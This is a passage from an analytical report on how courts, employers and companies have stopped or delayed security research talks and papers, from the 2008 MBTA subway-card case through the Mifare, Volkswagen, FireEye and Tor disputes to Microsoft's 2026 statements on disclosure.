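From 1:30 that afternoon, the order barred the students from providing any information or code that "would assist another in any material way" to attack the fare system. It did not ban the talk itself. Woodlock refused to stop them from saying the system was insecure, which he called "open to fair comment", and he said he would not "red pencil" their presentation if they went ahead. The EFF therefore overstates the order on its case page when it says the judge ordered the students to cancel the talk.

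But Woodlock had also warned the students that they risked prosecution, contempt of court and damages if they misjudged what the order allowed. Because he had just reasoned that drawing attention to a weak spot could help an attacker, even telling the audience that the attack worked might have broken the order. Granick objected that the students could not know in advance what they were allowed to say. Woodlock replied that people who had advertised free subway rides for life could work out what the order meant. The EFF advised them to cancel, which was surely the right advice for three undergraduates with one night to decide.

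The students were due to speak at one o'clock on Sunday, little more than a day after the order took effect. Brenno de Winter, a Dutch journalist and security analyst, gave a talk called "Ticket to Trouble" in their place, according to *MBTA v. Anderson, et al*, Chiesa's web page on the case. George O'Toole, the assigned judge, held his first hearing the following Thursday, when the conference was over. He lifted the order on 19 August, so the students could speak again, but they had missed their chance to address the conference.

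A ten-day order is short in most disputes, but it can easily outlast a conference. The MBTA had known about the talk for nine days before it sued. It filed on the last weekday before the talk, which, intentionally or not, left the students no time to get a second judge's opinion.

### What the MBTA made public

The report the students sent on Friday was meant only for the MBTA. The MBTA attached it to a manager's sworn statement as evidence. According to the MBTA's timeline, the report went onto the court's public docket at 2 p.m. on Saturday, half an hour after the order silencing the students took effect.

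The report went further than the slides. In *MIT students' report makes security recommendations to T*, Baxter and Bray (2008) write that it advised the MBTA to audit for tickets with forged codes and to keep balances in a central database. The students also wrote in the report that they had "purposefully omitted details of this checksum in any public disclosures". Cindy Cohn, the EFF's legal director, told O'Toole that the report contained the information needed to repeat the attack, and that if anyone in the courtroom had published that information, it was the MBTA.

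How much the MBTA gave away is less certain. The Tech first reported that some key information was still missing, and later that the slides and the report together were enough to duplicate the attack on the ticket. The MBTA rated the published material as having little or no sensitivity. Kelley swore that until the students supplied a longer analysis, his staff could not tell whether the students had really broken anything. The MBTA had a motive to play down its mistake, just as Cohn had a motive to play it up, but Kelley's statement is some evidence that the report did not contain complete instructions for the attack. Still, the students had meant to keep the report confidential. They gave the court their longer analysis under seal the following week, and the MBTA could have asked to file the report under seal too.

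For a time the order, read literally, stopped the students from discussing a document that anyone could download. On Monday 11 August the MBTA asked the court to limit the ban to "non-public" information. In the same filing it said the research might be a "prank". The general manager told the Boston Globe that the MBTA had dismissed or dealt with earlier claims about its cards and that he was confident it would do so again. The students could not publish the evidence that would have answered him. A week later Kelley swore that their work was not a prank and that it put the CharlieTicket at real risk.

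### The students' replies

On 12 August the students asked the court to reconsider. Their main argument in *Defendants Anderson, Ryan and Chiesa's Response to Plaintiff's Motion* (2008) was that the provision covers what people send to computers, not what they tell each other. They took the comma before "to a protected computer" to mean that both the transmission and the damage must be to such a computer. When Congress wanted to restrict speech elsewhere in the same Act, it used different words, forbidding people to communicate secret government information "to any person not entitled to receive it". When Congress added the provision in 1994 and revised it in 1996, its members talked about viruses.

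The students also had something close to a precedent. Federal prosecutors had convicted a man named McDanel under the Act for telling a messaging service's customers that the service was insecure, but on appeal the government itself asked the court to reverse the conviction. The students added that the emailed virus in the MBTA's example delivers harmful code to a computer, whereas their talk would not have sent code to any computer. The MBTA cited no case in which a court had applied the provision to speech.

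The second reply was that the order was a prior restraint. American courts are far more hostile to banning speech in advance than to penalizing it afterwards, because it is hard to judge speech before anyone has heard it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government invoked national security. The nearest precedent the other way was a lower court's 1979 order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing technical information about the hydrogen bomb. Lost subway fares are a much less serious harm than those at issue in either case.

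The MBTA answered that the First Amendment does not protect speech that is intended and likely to produce imminent crime, and that promising free rides to an audience of hackers was such speech. It pointed to a case against the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. Cohn replied that this and the MBTA's other incitement cases were about liability after publication, so they did not justify a ban beforehand. The facts also weakened the MBTA's argument, because the students planned to leave out the step that would make the crime possible, and the only MBTA official who had met them believed them. The MBTA's fallback argument, that the talk was a commercial advertisement for something illegal, was weaker still because the students were selling nothing.

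The MBTA's best argument was that the order did the students no harm if they never meant to reveal the missing checksum. The students said that this "gets the law backwards", since a court may not restrain people from doing something they do not intend to do. The order also covered much more than the checksum. The MBTA did not ask for a ban only on explaining how to calculate it, which would have let the students give most of their talk and been much harder to attack as vague.

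### How the order ended

At the hearing on 14 August, O'Toole left the order in place and told the students to hand over their correspondence with DEF CON, their class paper and the software they had planned to release, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014). The students had already supplied a 30-page analysis but objected to giving up the paper and the software, citing an appeals court decision that protects academics' unpublished research materials. Their refusal let the MBTA argue that nobody could know what they might reveal next.

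On 18 August the MBTA asked for an injunction against releasing non-public information until it could fix the ticket, which it estimated would take five months. It also made a new accusation. Its staff had identified a ticket from a photograph in the slides and traced related tickets through the fare system's records, and they said people had travelled on these without paying properly. Anderson had told The Tech, "we never rode the T for free."

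O'Toole refused the injunction the next day and dissolved the restraining order, which by his count could have run until Friday. His reasons are in the U.S. District Court's *MBTA v. Anderson, Transcript from Hearing on August 19, 2008* (2008). He found it unlikely that "transmission" included giving a lecture or publishing a paper. He accepted the students' reading of the comma and noted that "information" appears in a list of technical terms, next to "program", "code" and "command". He said the $5,000 loss was possible but that the MBTA had not established it.

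O'Toole assumed for the sake of argument that the students held undisclosed details that might help people forge tickets. He still ruled for them, because the statute the MBTA sued under probably did not apply. He also thought harm was less clearly imminent than before the conference. The first order had stopped the talk, which made it harder for the MBTA to justify another.

On 7 October the MBTA dropped its claims against the students for good, and two weeks later they met its technical staff, as Computerwoche's *With Lawsuit Settled, Hackers Now Working With MBTA* reported. The students and the MBTA announced their cooperation in December. The general manager, who had doubted the students' findings in August, praised their "cooperative spirit" in a release from the EFF. The students had offered roughly this cooperation before the suit, when they met Sullivan and agreed to write the report.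 It did not end the MBTA's trouble with forged fares, since other researchers examined Boston's cards again years later.

### What no court decided

No court ruled on whether the First Amendment allows a judge to ban a security talk. Woodlock acknowledged the constitutional problem and saw it as a matter of balance. O'Toole said he could decide the matter without addressing that problem. The case ended in a settlement, so no appeals court reviewed either order.

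The meaning of "transmission" also remained open. O'Toole said that his reading was "not a definitive resolution", and a trial judge's view at such an early stage does not bind other judges. He was thinking of lectures and written publications, and he did not say how he would treat a speaker who gave the audience working code. In *Boston subway restraining order quashed* (Tyre, 2008), James Tyre, who followed the case on a cryptography mailing list, raised the question of whether the tickets and cards were themselves computers, as the MBTA had alleged. If a court agreed that they were, a researcher who rewrote a magnetic stripe at home might be altering a protected computer.

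Nobody tested the claim about free rides either, or decided whether a researcher has a legal duty to warn a system's owner before speaking. Woodlock had counted the lack of warning against the students, while their lawyers said that "responsible disclosure" was a professional norm with no legal force. The MBTA had also accused MIT of negligence for not teaching the students to disclose properly, but the parties dismissed that claim in February 2009 without a ruling. If it had succeeded, universities would have had a strong reason to vet their students' conference talks.

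## Court orders in Europe: the Mifare, Volkswagen and FireEye cases

European courts start from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression but allows legal restrictions that a democratic society needs, for example to prevent crime or protect confidential information. A judge therefore has to weigh the harm a paper might do against the value of publishing it, without the strong American presumption against prior restraint. In July 2008, three weeks before the Boston order, a Dutch judge let Radboud University in Nijmegen publish an attack on a smartcard chip. Five years later an English judge stopped two of the researchers behind that attack from publishing one on car keys. In 2015 a Hamburg court banned some details of a security talk but allowed the rest.

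### The Mifare chip

The Dutch company NXP made the MIFARE Classic chip, which was in Boston's CharlieCard, London's Oyster card, the Dutch national transit card and passes to government buildings. In March 2008 a group under Bart Jacobs, a professor of computer security at Radboud University Nijmegen, showed that the chip's security was weak. According to a press release from Radboud University Nijmegen (2008), the university immediately told NXP and the Dutch government in confidence and held back the details. In June it sent NXP the finished article, which the group planned to present at a conference in Malaga in October.

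NXP objected and did not accept the university's offer to let an arbitrator set the publication date, Computable reported. In early July, NXP went to court in Arnhem to stop the article. The judge temporarily forbade the researchers to speak about it, according to Computable's *Krakers ov chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008), and then ruled for them on 18 July.

In a statement quoted by Out-Law, NXP said that an attacker who knew the chip's algorithm would still need considerable expertise, but would need little if attack software and equipment reached the public. It also said that some customers would need far longer than a few months to change their systems. According to DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008), NXP director Fred Rausch said the company had wanted to prevent large-scale cloning.

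The judge held that a ban would violate the researchers' freedom of expression. A restriction must serve a pressing social need that has been convincingly demonstrated, according to *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*, a summary by the European digital-rights group EDRi. The court's press release, in SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008), said that publishing scientific studies "carries a lot of weight in a democratic society", as does informing the public. People who know about a chip's flaws can take measures against them. The judge also found that the university had acted with due care.

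The judge said that any damage to NXP was the company's own responsibility, because it came from making and selling a flawed chip and not from the article. That is a good answer to a manufacturer seeking protection from the consequences of its own product, but it is less convincing for the transit companies and building owners who had bought the chip in good faith and would need years to replace it. Taken alone, the reasoning would also let a researcher publish any vulnerability without warning, since every vulnerability is somebody's mistake. But the judge had other grounds, including that Radboud had given NXP about seven months between the first warning and the planned publication.

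The origin of the information did not help NXP's case either. Karsten Nohl, a graduate student at the University of Virginia, had worked with others to break the chip's algorithm. He told SecureIDNews (*Nohl*, 2008) that they had reverse engineered it legally and without NXP's help. Despite the lawsuit, the Radboud group presented its paper in October as planned.

### Volkswagen and the origin of an algorithm

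An immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting unless the key contains a genuine chip. In the Megamos Crypto system, the car and the key share a 96-bit secret, and each checks that the other has it using a cipher, an encryption algorithm, whose design the makers kept confidential. Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo all used the system. EM made the chip under licence from Thales, the defence and electronics company that devised the algorithm.

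Roel Verdult and Baris Ege of Radboud and Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham decided to test it. Verdult and Garcia had worked on the Mifare paper. In the eventually published version of their paper, *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015) explain that local police had told them about unexplained car thefts. The police suspected that thieves were using "car diagnostic" devices to get past the immobiliser.

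The researchers needed the cipher's design to study it. They could have cut the chip open and examined its circuits under a microscope, but that would have cost about €50,000. Instead, they paid €1,000 for Tango Programmer, a product from the Bulgarian company Scorpio that makes replacement car keys. Scorpio's software had to contain the algorithm to work, so the researchers decompiled it into readable code and extracted the algorithm.

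They found three attacks:

- One exploited the design of the cipher. A thief who had eavesdropped on the car and key twice could work out the secret, but even the faster version needed some 560 trillion encryptions and a 12-terabyte table.
- Another exploited the fact that many keys were unlocked, or locked with a publicly known default PIN, so that anyone could overwrite the secret 16 bits at a time. It took 30 minutes, and the researchers used it to start several cars.
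- The last exploited weak secrets that some manufacturers had chosen. It took a few minutes on a laptop, with a table prepared in advance.

The researchers told EM in November 2012 and planned to publish at USENIX Security in August 2013. Volkswagen learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013. It sued the researchers and their universities in the High Court in London and got an emergency injunction without notice to them. Computable reported in 2015 that the case could go to an English court because Garcia had moved to Birmingham. The publisher was American, and the other two authors lived in the Netherlands, where the Mifare ruling would have been an unfavourable precedent for Volkswagen.

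The judge, Colin Birss, ruled on 25 June. The usual test for an interim injunction is mainly whether there is a serious question to try. Birss applied a stricter test, because under the Human Rights Act an English judge who bans publication before trial must be satisfied that the claimant is likely to win. According to Motorlaw's *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), a note by a lawyer, he took from an earlier House of Lords case that courts should be "exceedingly slow" to ban speech if the claimant will probably not succeed. He then had to predict whether Volkswagen and Thales, which he added to the case, would win a claim for breach of confidence.

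Whether the researchers had done anything wrong depended on how Scorpio had got the algorithm. An English judge had held in 1999 that the buyer of a product may take it apart and use what they learn, even if the maker had encrypted it, and both sides argued the case on that basis. So if Scorpio had got the algorithm by slicing open a chip, neither it nor the researchers had done anything wrong. If Scorpio had got it from a leak or a theft, the algorithm was still confidential, and the researchers had a duty to respect that if they should have realised where it came from.

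Nobody in court knew which was true. Birss refused to hold Scorpio's Bulgarian address or the broken English of its website against it. But he found the origin of the software "murky" and noted that the researchers had made little effort to find out more. Scorpio's disclaimer of responsibility for illegal use of its products also suggested to him that it knew they could help criminals. He concluded that the claimants would probably show at trial that the software was not legitimate, and that the researchers should have realized this.

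The remaining question was whether the public interest justified publication. Volkswagen said that publishing the algorithm would be "highly damaging" and "facilitate theft of cars", according to IOL's *VW blocks academics car hack paper*, while the researchers thought this was overblown. Birss accepted the value of academic free speech but weighed it against "another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". He also harshly criticised the researchers' refusal to wait, calling their appeal to responsible disclosure, an older name for coordinated disclosure, "a self-justification by defendants for the conduct they have already decided to undertake".

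### The case against the ruling

In a critique excerpted on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2013), the lawyer Robert Carolina and the cryptographer Kenneth Paterson argued from the published decision that Birss had misunderstood responsible disclosure. He described it as telling the manufacturer in advance, but left out that the researcher sets a publication date at the start and keeps to it. The date gives the companies in a supply chain a reason to act. Six months was a common allowance for hardware flaws, and these researchers had given nine. Birss accepted that they were not to blame for Volkswagen hearing so late, but still criticised them for not agreeing to a further delay.

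They were also puzzled that Birss had concluded so quickly from the doubts about Scorpio that it had probably misappropriated a secret. This is the weakest step in the ruling, because the published decision gives little evidence for it even though the whole injunction rested on it.

A larger difficulty is that the ban depended on how the researchers had obtained the algorithm much more than on the danger of publishing it. Carolina and Paterson noted that Birss himself had acknowledged that there were reasonably accessible ways to publish the algorithm without the owners' permission. If the researchers had spent €50,000 on slicing a chip, they could probably have published the same algorithm, and it would have been just as useful to a thief.

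The evidence on the danger is mixed. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, objected that the ban would not stop criminals from doing what they already did, and would keep everyone else from knowing what was wrong. Anyone could also buy Tango Programmer, as the researchers had. But a thief who wanted to build something better would get more use from the algorithm than from a €1,000 tool that kept it secret. The attack on the cipher was slow and expensive, but the quick attack on weak keys also required the algorithm, to calculate its table. Motorlaw answered Anderson that Volkswagen and Thales now knew about the flaw and could fix it, but that is hard to do for a chip in millions of keys that people already own.

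Birss seems to have given less weight to what a published attack teaches other designers. CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper* (2013) criticised the idea that only research on building secure systems has value, because most systems turn out to have flaws that engineers need to understand.

### Two years for one sentence

The injunction concerned the algorithm, which Volkswagen had asked the researchers to cut from the paper. They had refused. Carolina and Paterson wrote that two of the three weaknesses were not at issue, and Motorlaw thought the researchers could still impress their peers by showing that they had derived the algorithm. But the researchers took the order to cover much more. In a short public notice, *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2013) said that they could not publish "the technical contents" of the article until further notice.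 They also printed a cryptographic hash of the paper, a string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The hash revealed nothing about the contents, but once the paper came out, anyone could use it to check that they had written the paper by 2013.

Verdult, Garcia and Ege withdrew the whole paper. The organisers of USENIX Security later wrote that the order also bound "anyone who assists them". On its face, that included an American publisher, although an English court might have had trouble enforcing the order in the United States. Verdult still gave a talk in Washington that August, without the paper's technical core. The conference programme described a talk on the background to the work and some alternatives that rely on openly designed encryption (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2013).

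The paper also included advice for drivers, who could protect a key against the 30-minute attack by using a suitable radio reader to lock its memory and set a random PIN. The advice did not depend on publishing the cipher, but it went unpublished with the rest of the paper.

The universities contested the ban, but negotiations through lawyers made no progress for a long time. In autumn 2014 the two sides met informally in London, and Volkswagen agreed to publication if the authors removed one sentence, which described one component of the chip's calculations. Jacobs told Computable that the omission made it harder to reconstruct the whole algorithm for misuse and did not affect the science. The paper came out on 11 August 2015, and Verdult and Garcia presented it the next day. Its abstract still says that the authors publish the cipher "in full detail".

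The authors had kept in touch with the chip's maker throughout. In a closing passage quoted by SOLV (2015), they wrote that they understood companies had acted against the weak-key attack and the 30-minute attack. They mentioned no remedy for the flaw in the cipher, which Volkswagen had sued over. The two-year delay may therefore have helped with the other attacks, but the injunction was not aimed at those.

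The case never went to trial, and nobody established how Scorpio had got the algorithm. An interim order based on a prediction about the trial therefore settled the matter for two years. Jacobs said the affair did not encourage reporting flaws only to a manufacturer. Carolina and Paterson had predicted in 2013 that foreign researchers would become wary of working with British colleagues, because one British author could be enough to bring a joint paper before an English court. Garcia was not deterred. In 2016 he co-wrote another USENIX Security paper on Volkswagen, about its remote door locks. IEEE Spectrum's *Millions of Volkswagens can be unlocked by hackers* reports that the researchers had warned the company in late 2015.

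### FireEye and the details around a flaw

FireEye, an American security company, sold the Malware Protection System, which screens a company's web traffic. In 2015 Felix Wilhelm of ERNW, a German security firm, found several vulnerabilities in it. The fullest account is *Sending Mixed Signals*, a post by ERNW's founder, Enno Rey, on the firm's blog, Insinuator, so it gives ERNW's side.

ERNW first tried to reach FireEye in early April. At the end of June it sent FireEye a draft of the report it planned to publish after a 90-day wait. By then FireEye had released patches for the main flaws. FireEye complained that the draft said too much about the product's inner workings, arguing that readers didn't need these details to understand the flaws and that they could help attackers. ERNW thought readers needed some context to learn anything from the flaws. Still, it removed material several times,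 and it postponed publication each time FireEye asked it to wait for more customers to upgrade.

On 5 August seven people from the two companies went through the draft in Las Vegas and, according to Rey, shook hands on a compromise. Less than 24 hours later FireEye's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter, mostly about intellectual property, and wanted a signature by the following Monday. ERNW's lawyer promised a reply by 17 August. On 11 August ERNW sent a new draft that left out everything FireEye's lawyers had objected to in the letter. Two days later FireEye obtained an injunction from the Hamburg regional court. The injunction reached ERNW on 2 September, eight days before Wilhelm was due to speak at 44CON in London.

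FireEye gave a different account. SC Media reported that the company called the material a trade secret that "put our customers at risk" and said ERNW had refused to remove it, which Rey denied. Rey also declined to publish the legal papers, so outsiders cannot check the court's reasons or whether the judge knew about the draft of 11 August.

According to ERNW, the order covered details of the product's architecture but not the vulnerabilities themselves. Wilhelm gave the talk, with demonstrations. *Playing with Fire* (Wilhelm, 2015), the slides for the talk, opens with a disclaimer that the injunction prevented him from presenting "some accompanying details". ERNW also published a written report that FireEye had reviewed line by line. Rey called the boundary between the flaws and their context "quite blurred", but it was clear enough for Wilhelm to speak. He also had a week and an approved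 text to work with, while the Boston students had one night and a vaguer order.

### When a partial cut is enough

| | Mifare, 2008 | Volkswagen, 2013 | FireEye, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the court blocked | Everything, until the ruling. Then nothing. | The algorithm. The authors withdrew the whole paper. | Details of the product's architecture |
| For how long | Less than three weeks | Just over two years | No known end date. ERNW said it would publish nothing more. |
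| Where the material came from | Reverse engineering of a chip | A third party's software of uncertain origin | Study of the vendor's own product |

Cutting part of a publication works best when the sensitive detail is not the finding itself. FireEye's customers needed to know that its product had flaws and that they should install the patches, and they could learn both without a description of the product's architecture. The redaction met FireEye's concern. But if Rey's dates are right, ERNW had offered to make the same cut two days before the court ordered it, so the injunction added only a threat of punishment.

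In the Volkswagen case the algorithm was part of the finding, since the paper could hardly explain a flaw in a cipher without describing the cipher. Cutting the whole algorithm, as Volkswagen first asked, would have left other researchers unable to check the main result. The 2015 version cut only one sentence. The same cut would probably have been enough in June 2013 and saved two years, but it is less certain that Volkswagen would have accepted it then. By 2014 the company had had more time to respond, and a company that has just won an injunction has little reason to bargain.

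Removing the single sentence was also only a modest obstacle. Jacobs said only that leaving it out made reconstruction harder. Anyone with Tango Programmer and the researchers' skills could recover the missing step, as they had. The cut could delay people who wanted to copy a finished method, and Volkswagen mostly feared them.

It is hard to see what NXP could have asked the Radboud group to cut. Others had already worked out the algorithm, and NXP itself said the danger lay in the attacks the group had developed from it, which were the substance of the paper. Radboud could have agreed not to release working software, which would have addressed NXP's fear of ready-made tools but not its wish for more time. An embargo would have better met that wish, and the university had offered to let an arbitrator set one.

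Redaction also doesn't satisfy a company that objects to the finding itself. In December 2023, members of the Polish group Dragon Sector told a hacker conference in Germany that the train maker Newag had put software locks in its trains that stopped them from running after rival workshops serviced them. Newag denied it and sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition in June 2024 and for defamation that September. Both cases were still ongoing in May 2025, according to *Research Threats*.

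## Withdrawal without a court: refused clearance, threats and voluntary delay

Few of the publicly known withdrawn talks went to court. An employer or university may refuse to clear the material, a company may hint at a lawsuit it never files, and some speakers agree to wait. Nobody has to file papers or give reasons in such cases, so outsiders know less about them than about the lawsuits and often hear only one side.

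### Refused clearance: the Tor talk of 2014

Tor is free software that lets people use the internet anonymously by passing their traffic through a chain of computers run by volunteers. It also conceals the location of websites called hidden services. In 2014 Black Hat accepted a talk called "You Don't Have to be the NSA to Break Tor" by Alexander Volynkin and Michael McCord. Both worked at CERT, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which the US government funds. According to SecurityWeek's *Tor Security Talk Cancelled at Black Hat Conference*, they claimed in their abstract that an attacker with a few powerful servers and $3,000 could identify hundreds of thousands of Tor users and thousands of hidden services in a couple of months.

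About two weeks before the conference, lawyers for the university and the SEI told Black Hat that Volynkin could not speak. The only reason they gave, quoted in Black Hat's *A Schedule Update* (2014), was that the university and the SEI had not yet approved his materials for public release.

The talk may have been withdrawn because the researchers had submitted it without asking permission, because the lawyers realised that the work was legally risky, or because someone wanted to protect a police investigation. Later events make the last two explanations more plausible, but nobody has shown that either was the reason.

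The Tor Project, which maintains the software, had not asked for the cancellation. Its leader, Roger Dingledine, said the project had informally seen some of the materials but never the slides, and that things would have gone more smoothly if the researchers had told it everything. Bentham's Gaze's *How Tor's privacy was (momentarily) broken, and the questions it raises* (2015) calls the researchers' decision to withhold details strange, because CERT's job was to make sure software makers heard about flaws before criminals could exploit them.

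### What the Tor Project found

On 30 July, Dingledine, who posts as arma, described an attack on the live Tor network in *Tor security advisory* (arma, 2014). About 115 new relays had joined Tor on 30 January. The project's monitoring software flagged them at the time, but the developers decided the relays were too small a part of the network to worry about. The developers removed them on 4 July.

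Tor is designed so that no single relay can link users to the sites they visit. The first relay in a chain, the entry guard, has the user's IP address but not the site, while a later relay may have the site but not the user's address. To reach a hidden service, the user's software first looks it up on a relay that acts as a directory. When the attackers ran that directory relay, it sent the service's name back along the chain, encoded as a pattern of two kinds of data packet. Tor limited one of these kinds only in the outward direction, so relays could freely send it back towards the user. If the attackers also ran the user's entry guard, they could read the pattern there and match the service to the user's address.

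The 115 relays supplied about 6.4 percent of the network's entry-guard capacity. Because Tor's software changed guards from time to time, these relays served a significant share of users over five months. The attackers could learn that someone had looked up a hidden service, but probably not which pages that person loaded or whether they visited the site. Dingledine advised everyone who had run or used a hidden service between early February and 4 July to assume that the attack had affected them.

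The attack also exposed these people to anyone else who could read the pattern, including whoever ran a user's entry guard and any intelligence agency that had recorded the traffic and later broke the encryption between relays. Dingledine wrote that if this was research, it was irresponsible because it put users at risk indefinitely.

He also wrote that the project had spent several months trying to get information from the Black Hat speakers. Eventually they gave some hints about the packets, which led the developers to look for the attack. He thought the speakers were probably behind the attack but could not be sure, because they had stopped answering his emails. The project released a fix for relays about a week before the talk would have taken place. It closed this hole, but comparing traffic at both ends of a chain still worked.

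The defenders got some information from the researchers, but much less than a full report and only after months of asking. Princeton CITP's *Why were CERT researchers attacking Tor?* (2014) places the researchers' proposal to Black Hat between 18 February and 4 April, after the relays had joined the Tor network. If the speakers ran those relays, they were already attacking real users when they proposed the talk, and they continued for at least three more months.

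### What reached the police

In November 2015 the Tor Project's *Did the FBI Pay a University to Attack Tor Users?* alleged that the FBI had paid Carnegie Mellon at least $1 million to attack users of hidden services and search the results for criminals. The post did not name its source for the figure, and the FBI called the allegation inaccurate. The university responded in general terms, saying that it sometimes received subpoenas for information about its research, complied with lawful ones and was not paid for doing so, according to FCW's *CMU denies working for the FBI in targeting Tor users* (2015).

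A criminal case settled part of the dispute. Prosecutors had accused Brian Farrell of helping to run Silk Road 2.0, a drug market on a Tor hidden service. In the *Order on Defendant's Motion to Compel* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2016), Judge Richard Jones wrote that the SEI had identified Farrell's IP address during Defense Department-funded research on Tor. Law enforcement then obtained the address with a subpoena. The order also mentions meetings between the SEI and the Justice Department, but it does not support the claim that the FBI paid for the attack.

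Motherboard reported that the search warrant against Farrell mentioned about 78 IP addresses that had visited the sellers' section of the market. It also linked the SEI's data to other prosecutions, including one in which a man pleaded guilty to possessing child pornography. When Motherboard asked how the FBI knew there was anything to subpoena, a spokesperson referred the question to the university, which had nothing to add.

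Refusing clearance therefore kept the method from Tor's developers, but the police still got the results because the data could be subpoenaed for as long as the SEI kept it. The researchers could have prevented this by not recording strangers' addresses.

### Consent

None of these people had agreed to take part in research. The Tor Project wrote that there was no indication that the university's institutional review board, the committee that vets research on human subjects, had overseen the work. This is weak evidence that the board was not involved, because the university said so little in public. The project's main objection applied whether or not the board had overseen the work. It argued that security research must not "indiscriminately endanger strangers without their knowledge or consent".

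Judge Jones's order does not settle whether the researchers wronged Tor users. He was deciding whether the government had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, and researchers can wrong people without a search taking place. He held that Tor users lack a reasonable expectation of privacy in their IP addresses, because they disclose them to strangers who run relays, and that they were taking "a significant gamble". Dingledine replied, in Help Net Security's *FBI subpoenaed Carnegie Mellon University for Tor-using suspect's IP address*, that the judge had misunderstood the network. The guard relay does learn a user's address, but the attackers had to tamper with traffic at another point to find out what that user was looking for. Dingledine was right about how Tor works, and the order does not deal with the tampering.

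The researchers could not ask anonymous users for consent, but they could have tested the attack only on users and hidden services they had set up themselves, or in Shadow, a simulator that arma recommended for such work. Motherboard reported that the SEI had also submitted a paper on unmasking Tor users to an academic conference that year, apparently based on simulations, which makes it harder to argue that the live attack was necessary. A defender could point out that the data helped catch criminals, but the attack collected data on users of hidden services in general, whether or not the police suspected them of anything.

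CERT probably lost some trust as well. Schneier on Security's *Did Carnegie Mellon Attack Tor for the FBI?* (2015) argued that CERT had lost its credibility as an honest broker. Researchers had sent it unpublished flaws, trusting it to tell the people who could fix them, but when its own staff found a flaw, they told those people as little as they could.

### Threats without a lawsuit

In February 2007 IOActive, a Seattle security company, was due to show at a Black Hat event near Washington, D.C., how to clone the radio chips in building access cards. HID Global, which made such cards, objected, and IOActive withdrew the talk. Route Fifty's *Sue the messenger* gives both versions. HID said it had not threatened IOActive, only told it that the presentation violated an HID patent. IOActive felt threatened and said it could not afford the risk. Both accounts may well be accurate, since a small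 company has good reason to take a warning about patents as a threat.

A patent is an odd basis for stopping a talk. Patents are public documents, and explaining how a patented device works does not infringe one, although building a cloning device and using it on stage might. HID never had to argue infringement. Jeff Moss, Black Hat's director, left the decision to IOActive and promised to support the company either way. He worried that eventually only companies with big legal teams, such as IBM and Microsoft, would be able to send speakers.

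IOActive was bolder eight years later. According to *Research Threats*, a lawyer for the lock maker CyberLock threatened IOActive in 2015 with a suit under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The researcher, Mike Davis, posted the threat online, and IOActive published its findings the next day.

Companies can also apply pressure without lawyers. In July 2010 Varun Uppal and Gyan Chawdhary withdrew a talk about hacking high-speed trading systems because they would have lost a client by giving it. They never gave it anywhere else.

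Raphaël Rigo had two talks withdrawn under pressure from companies and eventually gave both. He pulled his Blue Coat research from SyScan in 2015, then presented it at Ruxcon, an Australian conference, and at Black Hat Europe. His Xerox talk came off the Infiltrate programme in early March 2021, and he gave it on 22 April. Infiltrate had cited "pending legal action", but no lawsuit seems to have followed, and it is unclear what changed before he gave the talk.

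### A letter that Digilock took back

In August 2024 Dennis Giese and a co-presenter were due to speak at DEF CON about digital locks, including some made by Digilock. Giese had shared his findings with the company months earlier and offered to discuss fixes, and it had seemed interested. On the afternoon before the Friday morning talk, Digilock sent him a cease-and-desist letter.

EFF, which had lawyers at the conference, agreed to represent Giese together with its former attorney Kurt Opsahl. Within 48 hours they had met Digilock's lawyers and arranged a conversation between Giese and the company's chief executive. Digilock withdrew the letter and told Giese how it planned to deal with the flaws. He added this information to his talk and gave it on Sunday, the last day of the conference.

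This is EFF's account of its own client's case, but the outcome is clear enough. In the 2008 Boston case, EFF represented speakers at the same conference but could not save their talk, because a judge had already issued an order. A letter can be negotiated away without a hearing. Giese also needed another slot, which DEF CON could find only because the event had two days left. Rigo, whose talk Infiltrate cancelled an hour beforehand, had no such chance.

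Digilock gained from the deal too. If it had kept up its threat and Giese had spoken anyway, the audience would have heard about the flaws without hearing what the company planned to do about them.

### Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse

Microsoft made its 2026 threat after the findings had been published, so there was no talk to stop. In April a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse began publishing unpatched Windows flaws, with working exploits, on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site. By late May there were six. The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases 'never justifiable' as researcher threatens to drop more* reported that attackers had used the first three in real intrusions and that the other three had no patches yet. The researcher accused Microsoft of deleting the account they used to report bugs, withholding rewards and removing their name from at least one advisory. Nobody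 has verified these complaints.

On 27 May Microsoft responded with a blog post, *A shared responsibility* (Microsoft, 2026). The company called releasing exploits for unpatched flaws "never justifiable" and described how its staff track criminals who look for such weaknesses. It then said that its Digital Crimes Unit would "continue bringing cases against these actors and those that enable their criminal activity". The post did not name Nightmare Eclipse, but someone who publishes a working exploit arguably enables criminals, and many researchers took the statement as a threat.

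Five days later, Microsoft said on social media that it had "no intention to pursue action" against people for conducting or publishing security research, according to The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*. The company added that it would work with law enforcement when someone breaks the law and maliciously causes real harm to customers. This withdrew most of the threat, but if criminals use a researcher's exploit, the researcher still has to rely on Microsoft's view of what is malicious.

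Microsoft wrote that it had not received the details before their release, but the researcher claimed to have reported them first, according to Simpson's *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026). If the researcher's claim is true, Microsoft's complaint about uncoordinated disclosure is much weaker.

Simpson also cites a US government survey in which 60 percent of researchers said that possible legal action could put them off working with a vendor. That figure measures expected rather than actual behaviour, and 92 percent of the researchers had used some form of coordinated disclosure. Katie Moussouris, who designed Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, thought that publishing an unpatched flaw was less than ideal but that keeping quiet about it was "far worse", and that threats from vendors drive researchers to keep quiet.

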